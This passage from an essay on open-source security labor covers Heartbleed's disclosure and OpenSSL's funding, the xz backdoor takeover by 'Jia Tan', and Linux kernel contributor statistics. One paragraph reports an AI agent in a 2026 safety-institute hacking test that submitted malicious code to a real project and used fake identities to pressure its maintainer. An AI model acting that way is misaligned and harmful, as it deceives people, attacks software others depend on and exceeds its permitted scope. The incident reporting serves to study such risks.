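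Google fixed its own servers the day Mehta discovered the flaw but did not tell OpenSSL's maintainers until April 1, eleven days later and one day after Cloudflare was warned. Two Google engineers wrote the correction. The maintainers learned that a second group had found the flaw and then released the correction on April 7, 17 days after Mehta's discovery.

All of the top 100 sites had the fix within 48 hours, but 3% of HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, pointed out that sites had to create new keys and obtain new certificates as well as update the software. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those, 14% kept the same private key, so the replacement gave them no protection. Three weeks after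 disclosure, the researchers began writing to the operators of vulnerable servers in two waves, which let them compare operators they had contacted with those they hadn't. The messages increased patching by 47%, so contacting operators was some of the most useful labor at this stage.

Attackers moved faster than many of these operators. The same study found no sign of attacks in traffic recorded at four sites before the announcement, but almost 700 sources tried to exploit the flaw afterwards, the first within 24 hours. Rescorla had worried that disclosure would prompt attacks like these, but his case for leaving flaws alone depends on a low chance of rediscovery. Two discoveries in twelve days suggest that the chance was high by the spring of 2014, at least for a flaw in code that had suddenly attracted attention.

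### Donations, contracts and one full-time developer

Steve Marquess, who handled the OpenSSL Software Foundation's money, described its finances that April in the essay *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, which Zeus News carries in full. The foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned far more from contracts, but its gross revenue had never exceeded $1 million a year in its five years.

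Many accounts of Heartbleed confuse the foundation's donations with its contract income. ACM Queue, for example, calculated that $2,000 buys about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's attention for more than half a million lines of code. That is true of the donations, but developers also lived on the contract income. The foundation charged $250 an hour, so even a full $1 million would have bought 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. That happens to match Marquess's estimate of the total labor on the project, given in a CNN story that *Your Internet security relies on a few volunteers* (McNeil, 2014) passed on.

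The larger problem was that customers paid for a new feature, an adaptation to their own systems or help with a government certification called FIPS 140-2. With very few exceptions, Marquess wrote, they paid for specific deliverables like these and not for reviewing code, improving its structure or managing releases. He thought the certification work arguably made the code worse and took scarce people away from improving it. He told CNN that no money went toward code review or audits.

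Henson was the only person working on OpenSSL full time. Three core volunteers helped him, and MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014) counted 11 developers in all. Henson earned his living from other OpenSSL work, but contracts seldom covered review, so he was probably working as a volunteer when he checked Seggelmann's change. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time people. In the week after disclosure, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10, which would have paid for 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate.

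### Would money have caught it?

Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* makes the argument in its title, and there is a good case for it. A paid team of six could have assigned a second reviewer to each change, and someone with no contract deadlines could have audited old code. Ben Laurie, a core volunteer, had spent a year auditing OpenSSL for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, about ten years earlier. He said in 2014 that volunteers no longer had time for such work.

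OpenSSL had been short of money for years, but that can't explain why this particular check was missing. With more money, the project would not have found a more obvious author than the co-author of the standard, or a reviewer who knew the code better than Henson. Even two good readers miss some mistakes, so a project that accepts thousands of changes will let a few through. Marquess wrote that "the mystery is why it hasn't happened more often".

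He also reported about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Some clients asked whether more money would help, and he had to turn work away. This suggests that the project was shorter of skilled people than of money. But most of the developers had day jobs, and occasional contract work was a poor reason to leave one. Secure salaries for maintenance might have attracted people whom hourly contracts couldn't.

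Buying the usual security tools would not have helped either. Wheeler found that several leading commercial code analyzers, including Coverity's, would have missed Heartbleed in their normal configurations. OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for them to follow. Ordinary fuzzers missed it too, because they look for crashes, and a program that reads too much memory usually keeps running. A fuzzer could find the flaw if combined with a tool that stops the program whenever it reads outside the permitted area. Hanno Böck did this with free software in 2015 and found Heartbleed in six hours, but his fuzzer had been much harder to combine with such a tool a year earlier.

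Wheeler's cheapest remedy is negative testing, which means giving a program input it should reject. A test with a false length would have exposed Heartbleed at once. A review checklist that required proof that the code validated every field an outsider could control would have exposed it too. Neither costs much money, but someone must have the time and the habit of doing it.

The project's own choices also mattered. OpenBSD founder Theo de Raadt criticized OpenSSL for using its own memory management to gain speed, which bypassed protections in OpenBSD's standard memory functions. Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* concludes from this that no number of readers can be relied on to catch a basic design problem. A larger paid staff might have simplified the code, but it might equally have spent its time on features customers requested.

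Wealthy companies made comparable mistakes. In February 2014, Apple fixed a flaw called "goto fail" in the encryption code of iOS, the iPhone's closed operating system. The code accepted certain invalid certificates, which sites use to prove who they are. Apple had tested that the code accepted valid certificates but not that it rejected these invalid ones, so negative testing would have caught this flaw too. The comparison helps in judging whether funding prevents such flaws, but not whether keeping code secret does, because Apple had published the source code of that particular library. Cisco, which had ample resources and a commercial interest in security, sold 16 networking products that contained Heartbleed but did not report the flaw before Google did.

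Lack of money therefore explains why OpenSSL had so few people who could look for flaws, but it explains less well why they missed Heartbleed. A single incident can't show what would have happened with a larger budget. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which technology companies began to fund such projects later that April, is a better test of whether funding helps.

### How many eyes are enough?

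Raymond defended his maxim by saying that in this case "there weren't any eyeballs". Marquess made the same point more carefully, telling Communications of the ACM that the maxim was valid but stressing the word "enough", since visible code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. Seggelmann said that very few of OpenSSL's many users took part in the project.

Datamation objects that this reasoning is circular. Any flaw that people find can be credited to enough eyes and any flaw they miss blamed on too few, so no flaw could ever count against the maxim. The objection is right about the slogan as people usually use it, but it doesn't apply to someone who counts the readers first and then uses the detection formula to predict how many flaws will survive. OpenSSL had one recorded reviewer for the heartbeat change and about two full-time workers for more than 400,000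 lines of code. Anyone who had checked those figures in 2013 could have predicted trouble without knowing about Heartbleed.

Hardly anyone did check, even though OpenSSL was sixteen years old and protected much of the world's online commerce. Marquess noted that security researchers had published many papers on it and would have been proud to find such a bug. If even this library had too few readers, public code and a large audience don't guarantee that any other project has enough. The defense therefore gives up most of what made the maxim attractive, because users would have to find out who has read each project's code.

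The volunteer's dilemma is one explanation for why so few people in such a large audience read the code. "Everybody's job is not anybody's job," the computer scientist Steven Bellovin told the New York Times. A year-long audit like Laurie's would have cost an individual user far more than it was worth. At the foundation's rate, a year of expert work would have cost about $500,000. Cloudflare estimated that the extra traffic from canceling its customers' old certificates after Heartbleed could cost $400,000 a month. Several large companies could probably have justified paying for an audit by themselves, but each could hope that another would do it.

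That fits what happened but doesn't prove the model. Companies may have assumed that someone had already audited OpenSSL, in which case they weren't weighing costs against benefits. Google and Cisco told the New York Times that they encouraged their engineers to look for bugs in OpenSSL during working hours, and the project's records credit several of those engineers with finding earlier bugs. So some companies were already paying people to look, but nobody had made sure that anyone read the new heartbeat code.

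## The xz backdoor: an attacker who volunteered

Heartbleed was an honest mistake. Ten years later, a contributor to xz, another thinly staffed project, deliberately added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The contributor, who used the name Jia Tan, had done useful work on the project for more than two years and had become one of its two maintainers.

### A compression library inside the login server

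XZ Utils, or xz, is a set of programs and a library, liblzma, for compressing files without losing data. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed its file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008. Files compressed in this format are about 70% of the size they would be in the older gzip format. The format spread through Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems that combine the kernel with thousands of upstream projects. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu used xz.

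Administrators usually log in to remote Linux servers through OpenSSH. Its server program, sshd, does not itself use liblzma, xz's compression library. However, Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified sshd to report its status to systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs. The modified sshd loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma. A library has the same access as the program that loads it, so anyone who controlled liblzma could interfere with logins on those systems. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not modified sshd in this way.

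The project's website, Tukaani, lists six people who worked actively on the project between about 2005 and 2007. By 2022 Collin was running it almost alone and without pay. According to a University of Calgary course page, the project's history contains 2,657 commits, and only 110 came from anyone other than Collin and Jia Tan.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox pieced together the events from mailing lists and code records. Tan's first patch, on October 29, 2021, was a harmless settings file for text editors. More patches followed. In April 2022 someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began to complain that Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized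 for being slow and mentioned that Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

Kumar wrote in June that the maintainer "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin replied the next day, "I haven't lost interest but my ability to care has been fairly limited". He mainly blamed long-term mental health problems, and reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy, added that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of the month Collin called Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

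Cox thinks the complainers were probably fakes. Many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, by the security company Kaspersky, adds that Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar spelling and grammar mistakes.

Tan gained authority in small steps:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Bug reports start going to Tan as well as Collin |
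| December 2022 | Tan adds changes to the shared code directly |
| March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| March 2023 | Google's automatic testing service starts sending its bug reports to Tan |
| January 2024 | Tan gains control of the project's web page |

Most of Tan's work was genuine. Collin later reviewed it commit by commit, and in his notes on Tukaani he marked most of the changes "OK" and identified only a few commits as part of the attack. Tan wrote tests and documentation and restructured part of the decompression code at Collin's request. Collin also noted that he eventually accepted some ordinary additions he considered useless because Tan "kept insisting" on them. By the Calgary count, Tan made 404 commits between becoming co-maintainer and the discovery of the backdoor, while Collin made 283.

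### The tampered releases

The technical preparations began in June 2023, when a "Hans Jansen" contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor would later need. Collin reworked it and Tan merged it. Tan then asked OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, to turn that feature off during its tests because the two were incompatible. An automatic check labeled the request "ready to merge" because Tan was a recognized maintainer of xz, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024). OSS-Fuzz soon accepted the request.

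On February 23, 2024, Tan added the backdoor's main code to the project, disguised as compressed files for testing. Compression projects need such files, and according to xz documentation written long before Tan arrived, many of them had no source more readable than the files themselves. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release archive, the bundle that distributions download, contained a malicious script that was not in the public repository, where the project keeps its code and history. Release archives normally contain some scripts that the repository lacks, so this one did not stand out. When a distribution built its package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code and put it into liblzma. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on an affected server without logging in.

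Bugs in the backdoor began to cause errors on Red Hat's distributions on March 4, reported by Valgrind, a tool that detects improper use of memory. Tan published a false explanation, then released version 5.6.1 on March 9 with the real fix in altered test files. On March 25 the Jansen account asked Debian to adopt the new version, and other unknown accounts quickly supported the request. A Debian contributor, Thorsten Glaser, objected to an outsider making such a large update and asked whether the package's regular maintainer was still active. One of the accounts answered that this maintainer hadn't uploaded anything in five years and asked, "can this just be fixed?" The attackers were now exploiting a shortage of labor at Debian, as they had exploited Collin's. Debian adopted version 5.6.1 on March 27.

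Meanwhile, systemd's developers had come close to blocking the attack without knowing about it. On March 5 they accepted a change that removed liblzma from the systemd library that sshd loaded, as part of a general effort to reduce systemd's dependencies. Once distributions adopted that version, the backdoor would have had no route into sshd. Cox notes speculation that the attacker knew about the change and hurried because of it.

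### A benchmark with too much noise

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, exposed the backdoor. He had been running a speed test and wanted to quiet everything else on the machine, as he explained on the day of the disclosure in a discussion on the Linux news site LWN titled *A backdoor in xz* (2024). He was correcting the usual story, which *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) repeats, that he noticed logging in took half a second too long.

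Freund gave more detail on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024). A colleague's patch had made one operation about 1% to 2% slower, but the results varied too much between runs to measure the difference well. While looking for the cause of the variation, Freund saw that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time to reject automated login attempts from strangers. The time was going into liblzma, which sshd had no reason to use. He then remembered that Valgrind had reported errors involving the same code a few weeks earlier, after some software updates, and that he had dropped the problem because he had to travel. He said he stopped and restarted the new investigation a couple of times, and was not sure he would have pursued it without the earlier errors.

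Freund tried to reproduce the problem with the source archive that GitHub generates from the repository. That copy worked normally, because only Tan's archives contained the malicious script. Freund warned Debian and a private mailing list for distributions on March 28 and told the public on March 29, five weeks after the first tampered release. His message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), shows a rejected login taking 0.81 seconds instead of 0.30. He also noted that distributions had adopted the bad versions mostly in pre-release editions, so few ordinary servers were exposed.

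### Openness and luck

*The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack*, an article in The Intercept, quotes a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that the discovery "was only possible due to the open nature of the project". There is a good case for this. Freund could follow the trail from sshd to liblzma, compare the release archive with the repository and identify the commits that introduced the hidden files. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and another programmer wrote a script that checked whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable. Freund could publish the code and the script with his own findings. With a closed product, he would probably have had to report the problem to the vendor and wait, and the person who handled his report might have been the attacker. Freund did not report the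 problem to xz because one of its maintainers seemed to be responsible.

But "only possible" is an overstatement. Freund's first clue was processor use, which he could also have measured in a closed program, and Codenomicon could have found Heartbleed without OpenSSL's source. No routine review caught the backdoor, although Collin, the distributions' packagers and Google's testing service each handled some part of the attack without recognizing it. Even a change in plain text got through, in which a stray period in a build file disabled a security feature of the xz program. The records list Collin as having accepted that change, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the period.

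In the detection formula, the chance p that a reader would spot the backdoor's main code was close to zero, because the code was inside a compressed file that no person could read. The chance of finding the malicious script was zero for anyone reading only the repository. Adding readers would not have helped much with either. Linus's law depends on the code people can read being the code they run, and here the two differed.

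Raymond's original point about debugging holds up better. The backdoor produced symptoms, and Freund, a user with unusual skills and tools, happened to investigate them. But those symptoms came from faults in the attacker's work, and a faster backdoor without the memory errors might have gone unnoticed for years. Freund wrote that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences". Openness made the investigation fast and the result easy to confirm, but luck played a large part in starting it.

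### When a project cannot refuse help

The shortage of people left few at OpenSSL to catch a mistake, and at xz it also influenced who took charge. Collin could leave patches unanswered, as his critics complained he was doing, or share the work with the one person who kept volunteering. Checking that person's work thoroughly would have taken time he didn't have.

The volunteer's dilemma helps explain why the person who turned up might be an attacker. An honest volunteer compares the cost of maintaining a dull library with a benefit that everyone shares. An attacker also gains control of the library, and may therefore be willing to do the work when nobody else is. Suppose that a maintainer picks a helper at random from everyone who offers, that one attacker always offers, and that honest people from a large pool decide independently, with λ of them offering on average. The chance of picking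 the attacker is then

(1 − e^(−λ))/λ.

In the earlier example of the dilemma, where the burden of helping is half the benefit, the average number of volunteers levels off near 0.69 in a large group. A maintainer choosing at random between these volunteers and an attacker would pick the attacker 72% of the time. With an average of five honest candidates, the figure falls to 20%. In practice, maintainers usually promote whoever has done the most good work, which favors an attacker who can work on the project full time. Tan may have been paid, and so not strictly a volunteer, but Collin could not have known that.

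The usual defenses also take labor. Lins and colleagues suggest requiring a second person to approve every change, but some projects have only one maintainer, and at xz the second person was the attacker. They also suggest requiring new maintainers to prove their identity. That would make anonymous attacks harder, though criminals can steal an identity or bribe its owner, and people who write privacy tools may have good reasons to hide their identities from their governments. Paying maintainers would address the shortage more directly. Lins and colleagues argue that financially secure maintainers have more time for review, are less likely to pass sensitive tasks to people they can't fully trust, and cost more to bribe. This is plausible, but we can't test it against the xz case, since nobody was paying Collin.

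### Later attempts and new precautions

Two weeks after the disclosure, the OpenSSF and OpenJS foundations warned maintainers about similar takeovers. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, describe emails to OpenJS, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The senders used different names but similar wording. They demanded urgent fixes for unspecified vulnerabilities and asked to become maintainers of a project they had hardly worked on. OpenJS refused, and its staff noticed a similar pattern at two projects outside the foundation. In the alert, the foundations list warning signs, including endorsements from unknown accounts and pressure to hurry a review, and advise maintainers to be wary of messages that make them feel they aren't doing enough. However, nobody has shown that these senders planned a backdoor, and some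 impatient users behave similarly.

An AI agent made a clearer attempt in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a hacking test submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. SC Media reports that an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. Here a reader did catch the attack, but the agent was a stranger who needed approval for its code, whereas Tan could approve his own. The institute had given the agent internet access and turned off safety filters, and it cautions that it can't say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. Still, the agent's campaign took at most four days, while the one against Collin took more than two years. If software can run the fake accounts,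 attackers could target many more projects.

Arch Linux began building xz from the project's repository on March 28, 2024, and the operating system Haiku switched to automatically generated copies of the repository two days later. These changes mean that people run the same code they can read in the repository, but a maintainer could still hide an entire backdoor there. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) mentions a new tool, backseat-signed, that helps verify that a distribution's package comes from the upstream source. The paper itself looks for ways to spot suspicious contributors from their activity. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) noted that individual commits are hard to judge because a malicious change and an honest bug can look the same.

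Software may also get better at examining compiled programs. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by comparing compiled versions of xz from before and after the backdoor. AI models summarized the differences, then classified the changes as malicious or harmless. GPT-5 correctly classified them as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini did so only when given GPT-5's summaries instead of its own. The method is promising because it doesn't depend on readable source code, although GPT-5's training data may have included information about this famous attack.

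Collin removed the feature that the backdoor had used and published clean releases and his review notes on May 29, 2024. His page *xz backdoor* (2024) records that he opened a donation account in January 2025. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, now helps as a supporting maintainer, but the project's website still describes xz as "mostly a single-person project".

### What one case can establish

The xz records show that an outsider can gain control of an essential project by doing its work, and they document nearly every step. Motives are less certain, and nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The XZ Utils credits file attributes the backdoor to Tan "and the team behind him", but Securelist also considers that one person may have run all the accounts, or that someone recruited or pressured an honest developer in early 2024 after unrelated users had complained. In that last case, nobody planned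 the 2022 takeover. Collin's shortage of help would still have left one account able to publish a tampered release, but the attacker would not have gained access by exploiting that shortage.

A single case also can't show how common such attacks are. Cox wrote that xz appeared to be the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes planted backdoors as relatively uncommon but notes that reports of them have continued for years. An older example is the file server vsFTPd, whose official distribution once gave full control of the machine to anyone who entered a smiley face as the username. Such reports leave out any backdoors that nobody has found.

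In *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), Schneier argues that because catching the xz backdoor took so much luck, similar operations have probably succeeded before. The reasoning is sound, but how many backdoors remain hidden depends on the discovery rate. If people discover one backdoor in ten, each known case implies about nine hidden ones, but if they discover nine in ten, there are hardly any. Freund's account suggests that the discovery rate is low, but the xz backdoor slowed down logins, which made it easier to find than one that works properly, so it is a poor guide to the rate.

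Strangers who offer to help a tired maintainer and then look after the project well for years also go unrecorded. Without a count of them, a maintainer can't tell from the xz case how suspicious to be of the next person who offers.

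## Who does the work: payroll counts and contributor surveys

Lasse Collin maintained xz without pay, and Stephen Henson lived on contracts that seldom covered reviewing OpenSSL's code. In contrast, companies pay for most of the work on the Linux kernel, the project from which Raymond drew his maxim, and have for at least twenty years.

### Counting the kernel's employers

Corbet (2024), in *Some 6.9 development statistics*, recalls that in 2007 many people still believed that volunteers wrote and maintained most of the kernel. He and his colleagues at LWN then matched each accepted change to its author's employer and found that most kernel developers were doing paid work. LWN has repeated the count for most releases since.

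A change carries its author's name and email address but no "Paid-for-by" line, as LWN's *Who wrote 2.6.23* puts it, so the people counting have to do some guessing about who paid for the work. In the *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report*, Corbet and Kroah-Hartman (2017) look for a company email address or a note about sponsorship in the code, and otherwise ask the developer. In their tables, "(None)" covers developers known to work on their own time without pay from any company, and "(Unknown)" covers those whose employer, if any, they could not establish. Consultants have a separate line.

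Kernel release 6.19 came out in February 2026 with 14,344 changes. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) lists 554 of them (3.9%) under "(None)" and 1,410 (9.8%) under "(Unknown)". Known volunteers therefore wrote about 4% of the changes, and volunteers wrote at most about 14%, counting every unknown contributor as one. The proportions were similar in *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel* (Corbet, 2025) and *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026). For older releases, the table below uses earlier counts from LWN and the 2017 report.

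| Release | Year | (None) | (Unknown) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6.23 | 2007 | 9.0% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| 3.7 | 2012 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 19.2% |
| 4.8 to 4.13 | 2016–2017 | 8.2% | 4.1% | 12.3% |
| 6.9 | 2024 | 6.8% | 7.4% | 14.2% |
| 6.15 | 2025 | 6.4% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 3.9% | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 4.2% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

Since 2017, the share of known volunteers has fallen by about half, while the unknown share has nearly tripled and their combined share has grown. Some people whom LWN would once have traced and listed under "(None)" may now be among the unknowns, so the drop in known volunteers doesn't prove that volunteers are disappearing.

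The true figure probably lies well inside the range. Between releases 4.8 and 4.13, 1,670 people contributed to the kernel for the first time. Of these, 999 already worked for a company that supported their contribution, 266 were working on their own time, and the status of the other 405 was unknown. Volunteers made up 21% of the newcomers whose status Corbet and Kroah-Hartman knew. If the same proportion held for the unknown changes in 6.19, volunteers would have written about 6% of that release. The real figure is probably higher, because an employee with a company email address is easier to identify than someone writing from a private account.

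Even the upper limit assumes that everything a paid developer contributes is paid work. LWN assigns each developer, not each change, to an employer, so a patch that a Google engineer writes in their free time counts as Google's. If 5% of the changes credited to companies and consultants in 6.19 were unpaid, they would add about four percentage points to the volunteers' share. That would double the figure for known volunteers and still leave more than four-fifths of the work paid.

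### Why kernel volunteers don't stay volunteers

Corbet and Kroah-Hartman thought the most likely reason for the decline up to 2017 was that kernel developers were scarce, so anyone who could get code accepted soon had job offers. Companies had also begun to train their own developers. Sixty percent of the newcomers in the 2017 report did their first kernel work for an employer, including 128 at Intel. Because many of the senior developers had started out as volunteers, Corbet and Kroah-Hartman considered whether a shortage of volunteers might one day lead to a shortage of developers, but they saw little cause for alarm.

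Many newcomers have joined since. Release 6.15 had 2,068 developers, 262 of them new. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* that by October 2026, release 7.3 had 3,021 developers and 807 newcomers, both far above the numbers of a year earlier. Corbet attributes the growing share of unknowns to this influx, and he suspects that many of the newcomers are using AI tools to find bugs and write patches.

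Many newcomers leave quickly. Corbet followed the 5,424 people who first contributed to the project in one of the 5.x releases, between early 2019 and mid-2022. Of these, 36% never contributed to another release, 16% contributed to just one more, and just under 20% were still active in 2025. People who leave after one release can still make useful fixes, such as repairing a driver, but they don't gain much experience, and the Chromium data suggested that reviewers' experience protected code better than their number did.

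### Who lets the changes in

Paid staff dominate even more among maintainers than among patch authors. When kernel maintainers accept someone else's patch, they add a "Signed-off-by" line, which states that the code can legally go into the kernel and records who handled it. In 6.19, developers in the "(None)" group added 1.6% of these lines and unknown developers added 3.1%. Volunteers therefore handled less than 5% of other people's patches, even if all the unknown developers were volunteers.

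Meta wrote 2.6% of the changes in Linux 6.19, but its maintainers added 11.8% of the sign-offs, more than any other company's. Google's maintainers added 9.9%. Control is less concentrated than it used to be. In the 2017 report, the staff of five employers handled over half of all patches, while the top five in 6.19 handled about 47%.

A sign-off only loosely indicates that somebody reviewed the code. A "Reviewed-by" line indicates it more directly, and 56% of the changes in 6.19 had one, up from 50% in 6.15. Maintainers may have read many of the others without adding the line. A few developers do a large share of the recorded reviewing. Charles Keepax reviewed 310 changes in the 70 days of the 6.19 cycle, more than four a day including weekends, mostly in the code that drives sound hardware. In 6.9, 19 people averaged at least one review a day. The kernel has thousands of contributors, but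 the n in the detection formula is the much smaller number of people who regularly read other people's changes.

In the 2017 count, the most prolific reporter of kernel bugs was Intel's automatic testing service, with 223 reports, or 5% of those that developers credited. Corbet and Kroah-Hartman nevertheless wrote that the kernel would always depend on its users to test it, because many problems appear only on hardware or under workloads that the developers don't have. This reliance on users for testing is the part of Raymond's account that has held up best.

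### Small libraries

Most open-source projects have nothing like this payroll. Surveys suggest that xz's staffing was less unusual than its fame. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to keep their projects up to standard for its corporate customers, 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid. Tidelift had a commercial interest in showing that maintainers needed money, but because it recruited maintainers to pay them, its survey probably also reached more paid maintainers than usual.

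Commit counts don't depend on who answers a survey. In *Census II* (2022), Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School and his coauthors used scans of companies' software to find the open-source packages those companies relied on most. In 23% of the about fifty leading projects they looked at closely, a single developer had written more than 80% of the code added in the period they examined. Others may review changes or answer questions, but such a project would be in serious trouble if that developer left.

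Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou used similar data in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) to estimate what open source is worth. They put the cost of rewriting the widely used packages from scratch, once, at $4.15 billion. If open source did not exist and every company had to write its own version of each package it used, the cost by their estimate would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. Five percent of developers created 96% of this larger value, so an average developer in that group accounted for roughly 450 times as much value as an average developer outside it.

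The $8.8 trillion figure overstates what companies would pay, because many would do without a package rather than write it themselves. The concentration of that value among relatively few contributors is the more useful result. A package's value in this calculation depends on how many companies use it, so someone who maintains a small library inside thousands of products accounts for a large amount. A rather small group of people could therefore introduce, or overlook, flaws that affect much of the economy. The estimate does not show how many of them are paid for the work. Kernel figures can't fill that gap, because the kernel is where companies have invested most visibly.

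### Two percent of the time

Developers who are paid to write open-source code aren't necessarily paid to make it secure. The best-known attempt to measure the difference is the Linux Foundation's *Report on the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey* (FOSS stands for free and open source software). Nagle conducted the survey with David Wheeler, who had analyzed Heartbleed in 2014, and three others. They wanted to know how to encourage enough maintenance and security work on the most heavily used projects, so they wrote to those projects' contributors and also published an open invitation. Nearly 1,200 people responded, and just under half said their employers paid them for time spent on open source.

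On average, respondents spent 2.27% of their contribution time responding to security issues, or about 14 minutes a week for someone who gives ten hours a week to open source. They did not want to raise that share by much. The Linux Foundation lists both the lack of security work and the difficulty of motivating people to do it among the main concerns from the survey.

The 2.27% figure relies on respondents' estimates of their own time, and people estimate time poorly, particularly for tasks that come in short interruptions. "Responding to security issues" also describes the later steps of security labor better than the earlier ones. A developer who checks the length of every input while writing ordinary code, or who spots a missing check in a colleague's patch, is preventing vulnerabilities but would probably count that time as coding or review. The true share of effort that makes software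 safer is therefore higher than 2.27%, though nobody knows by how much.

A percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the project. If a hundred people each contribute ten hours a week and spend 2.27% of that time on security, the project gets about 23 hours of security work a week, more than half of a full-time job. Two people working the same hours would provide 27 minutes between them. The larger project could leave security to one specialist, while the two people in the smaller one have to handle every report themselves, whatever their interests.

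The 2020 figure of 2.27% is now best treated as a baseline. Tidelift's respondents reported spending 4% of their time on security in 2021 and 11% in 2024. Both numbers are higher than the 2020 figure partly because Tidelift asked maintainers, who receive the vulnerability reports, while the Linux Foundation's survey included contributors of all kinds. Comparing Tidelift's two surveys is fairer, and shows that the share nearly tripled in three years. It is less clear whether this is good news, because maintainers may have been auditing more code, or they may have been answering more questionnaires from corporate users and more reports from automatic scanners.

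### What people choose to do for nothing

Respondents to the 2020 survey most often said that they contributed because they needed a feature or fix, enjoyed learning, or wanted creative and enjoyable work. Money came near the bottom of the list. Corbet and Kroah-Hartman collected similar answers from kernel developers, but these developers, nearly all in paid jobs, mentioned money more readily. Jens Axboe, then at Facebook, said he enjoyed the challenge and liked knowing that his code ran on billions of devices, and added that it was his job. Linus Walleij of the engineering group Linaro wrote that it was satisfying to have equals recognize one's talent. Thomas Gleixner, who ran a Linux consultancy, said it was fun but that he also did it to earn his living.

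These motives work well for producing software. Raymond observed that good programs usually begin with something that annoys their author. But the same motives work badly for much of security labor. A person who needs a fix will write it, but nobody has that need when no honest user ever triggers the vulnerability. Someone who likes learning may enjoy their first few vulnerability reports and find the fiftieth much like the others. Someone who wants creative work may not find it in security, which one respondent to the 2020 survey called a "soul-withering chore".

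Because volunteers choose their own tasks, these preferences leave some work undone. In a company, a manager who sees that nobody is handling vulnerability reports can assign them to someone, but a volunteer project has no such manager. If each of twenty contributors ranks triage fifth among possible jobs and has time for only three, nobody does triage, even though all twenty agree that it matters. This can happen simply because contributors are busy with work they prefer, without anyone waiting for someone else to step forward, as people do in the volunteer's dilemma.

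But the shortage is worse at some steps than at others. Finding a serious flaw in famous software can be an absorbing puzzle, and it brings prestige and sometimes a bounty. Showing that a report is mistaken or preparing a fix for old releases earns little recognition. Volunteers who follow their own interests therefore tend to report more flaws than maintainers can process. Adding people who like finding flaws makes this worse unless some of them also stay to fix what they find.

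Some people enjoy the dull work, or at least feel responsible for it, like the subjects in the bonus experiment who volunteered at once. But when Gleixner was asked in 2017 what the kernel community needed, he named more capacity for reviews, even though most of the project's reviewers were salaried.

### What companies pay for

Companies assign tasks, so they could in principle fill the gaps that volunteers leave, but the tasks they choose depend on what they get from the work.

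Hardware makers are the largest group of kernel employers. Intel, Renesas, AMD, Qualcomm, NVIDIA, NXP and Arm together wrote about 30% of the changes in 6.19. These companies write drivers because a chip that Linux can't operate is hard to sell to Linux users. The effect is even clearer in lines of code. AMD accounted for 6.6% of the changes in 7.0 but 17.2% of the lines, largely because of its graphics driver. In 7.3, definitions for a new generation of AMD graphics hardware and the related code made up about a third of the changes in the first test version.

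Other companies pay for features and for influence. Red Hat and SUSE sell Linux distributions and have to support them for years. Meta and Google run enormous numbers of Linux servers, and employing maintainers gives them people who understand the code and a say in what goes into it. Publicity is another motive. BayLibre, an engineering firm, announced that its 199 changes to release 7.2 ranked it 18th among contributing companies, which gives potential clients strong evidence of its skills.

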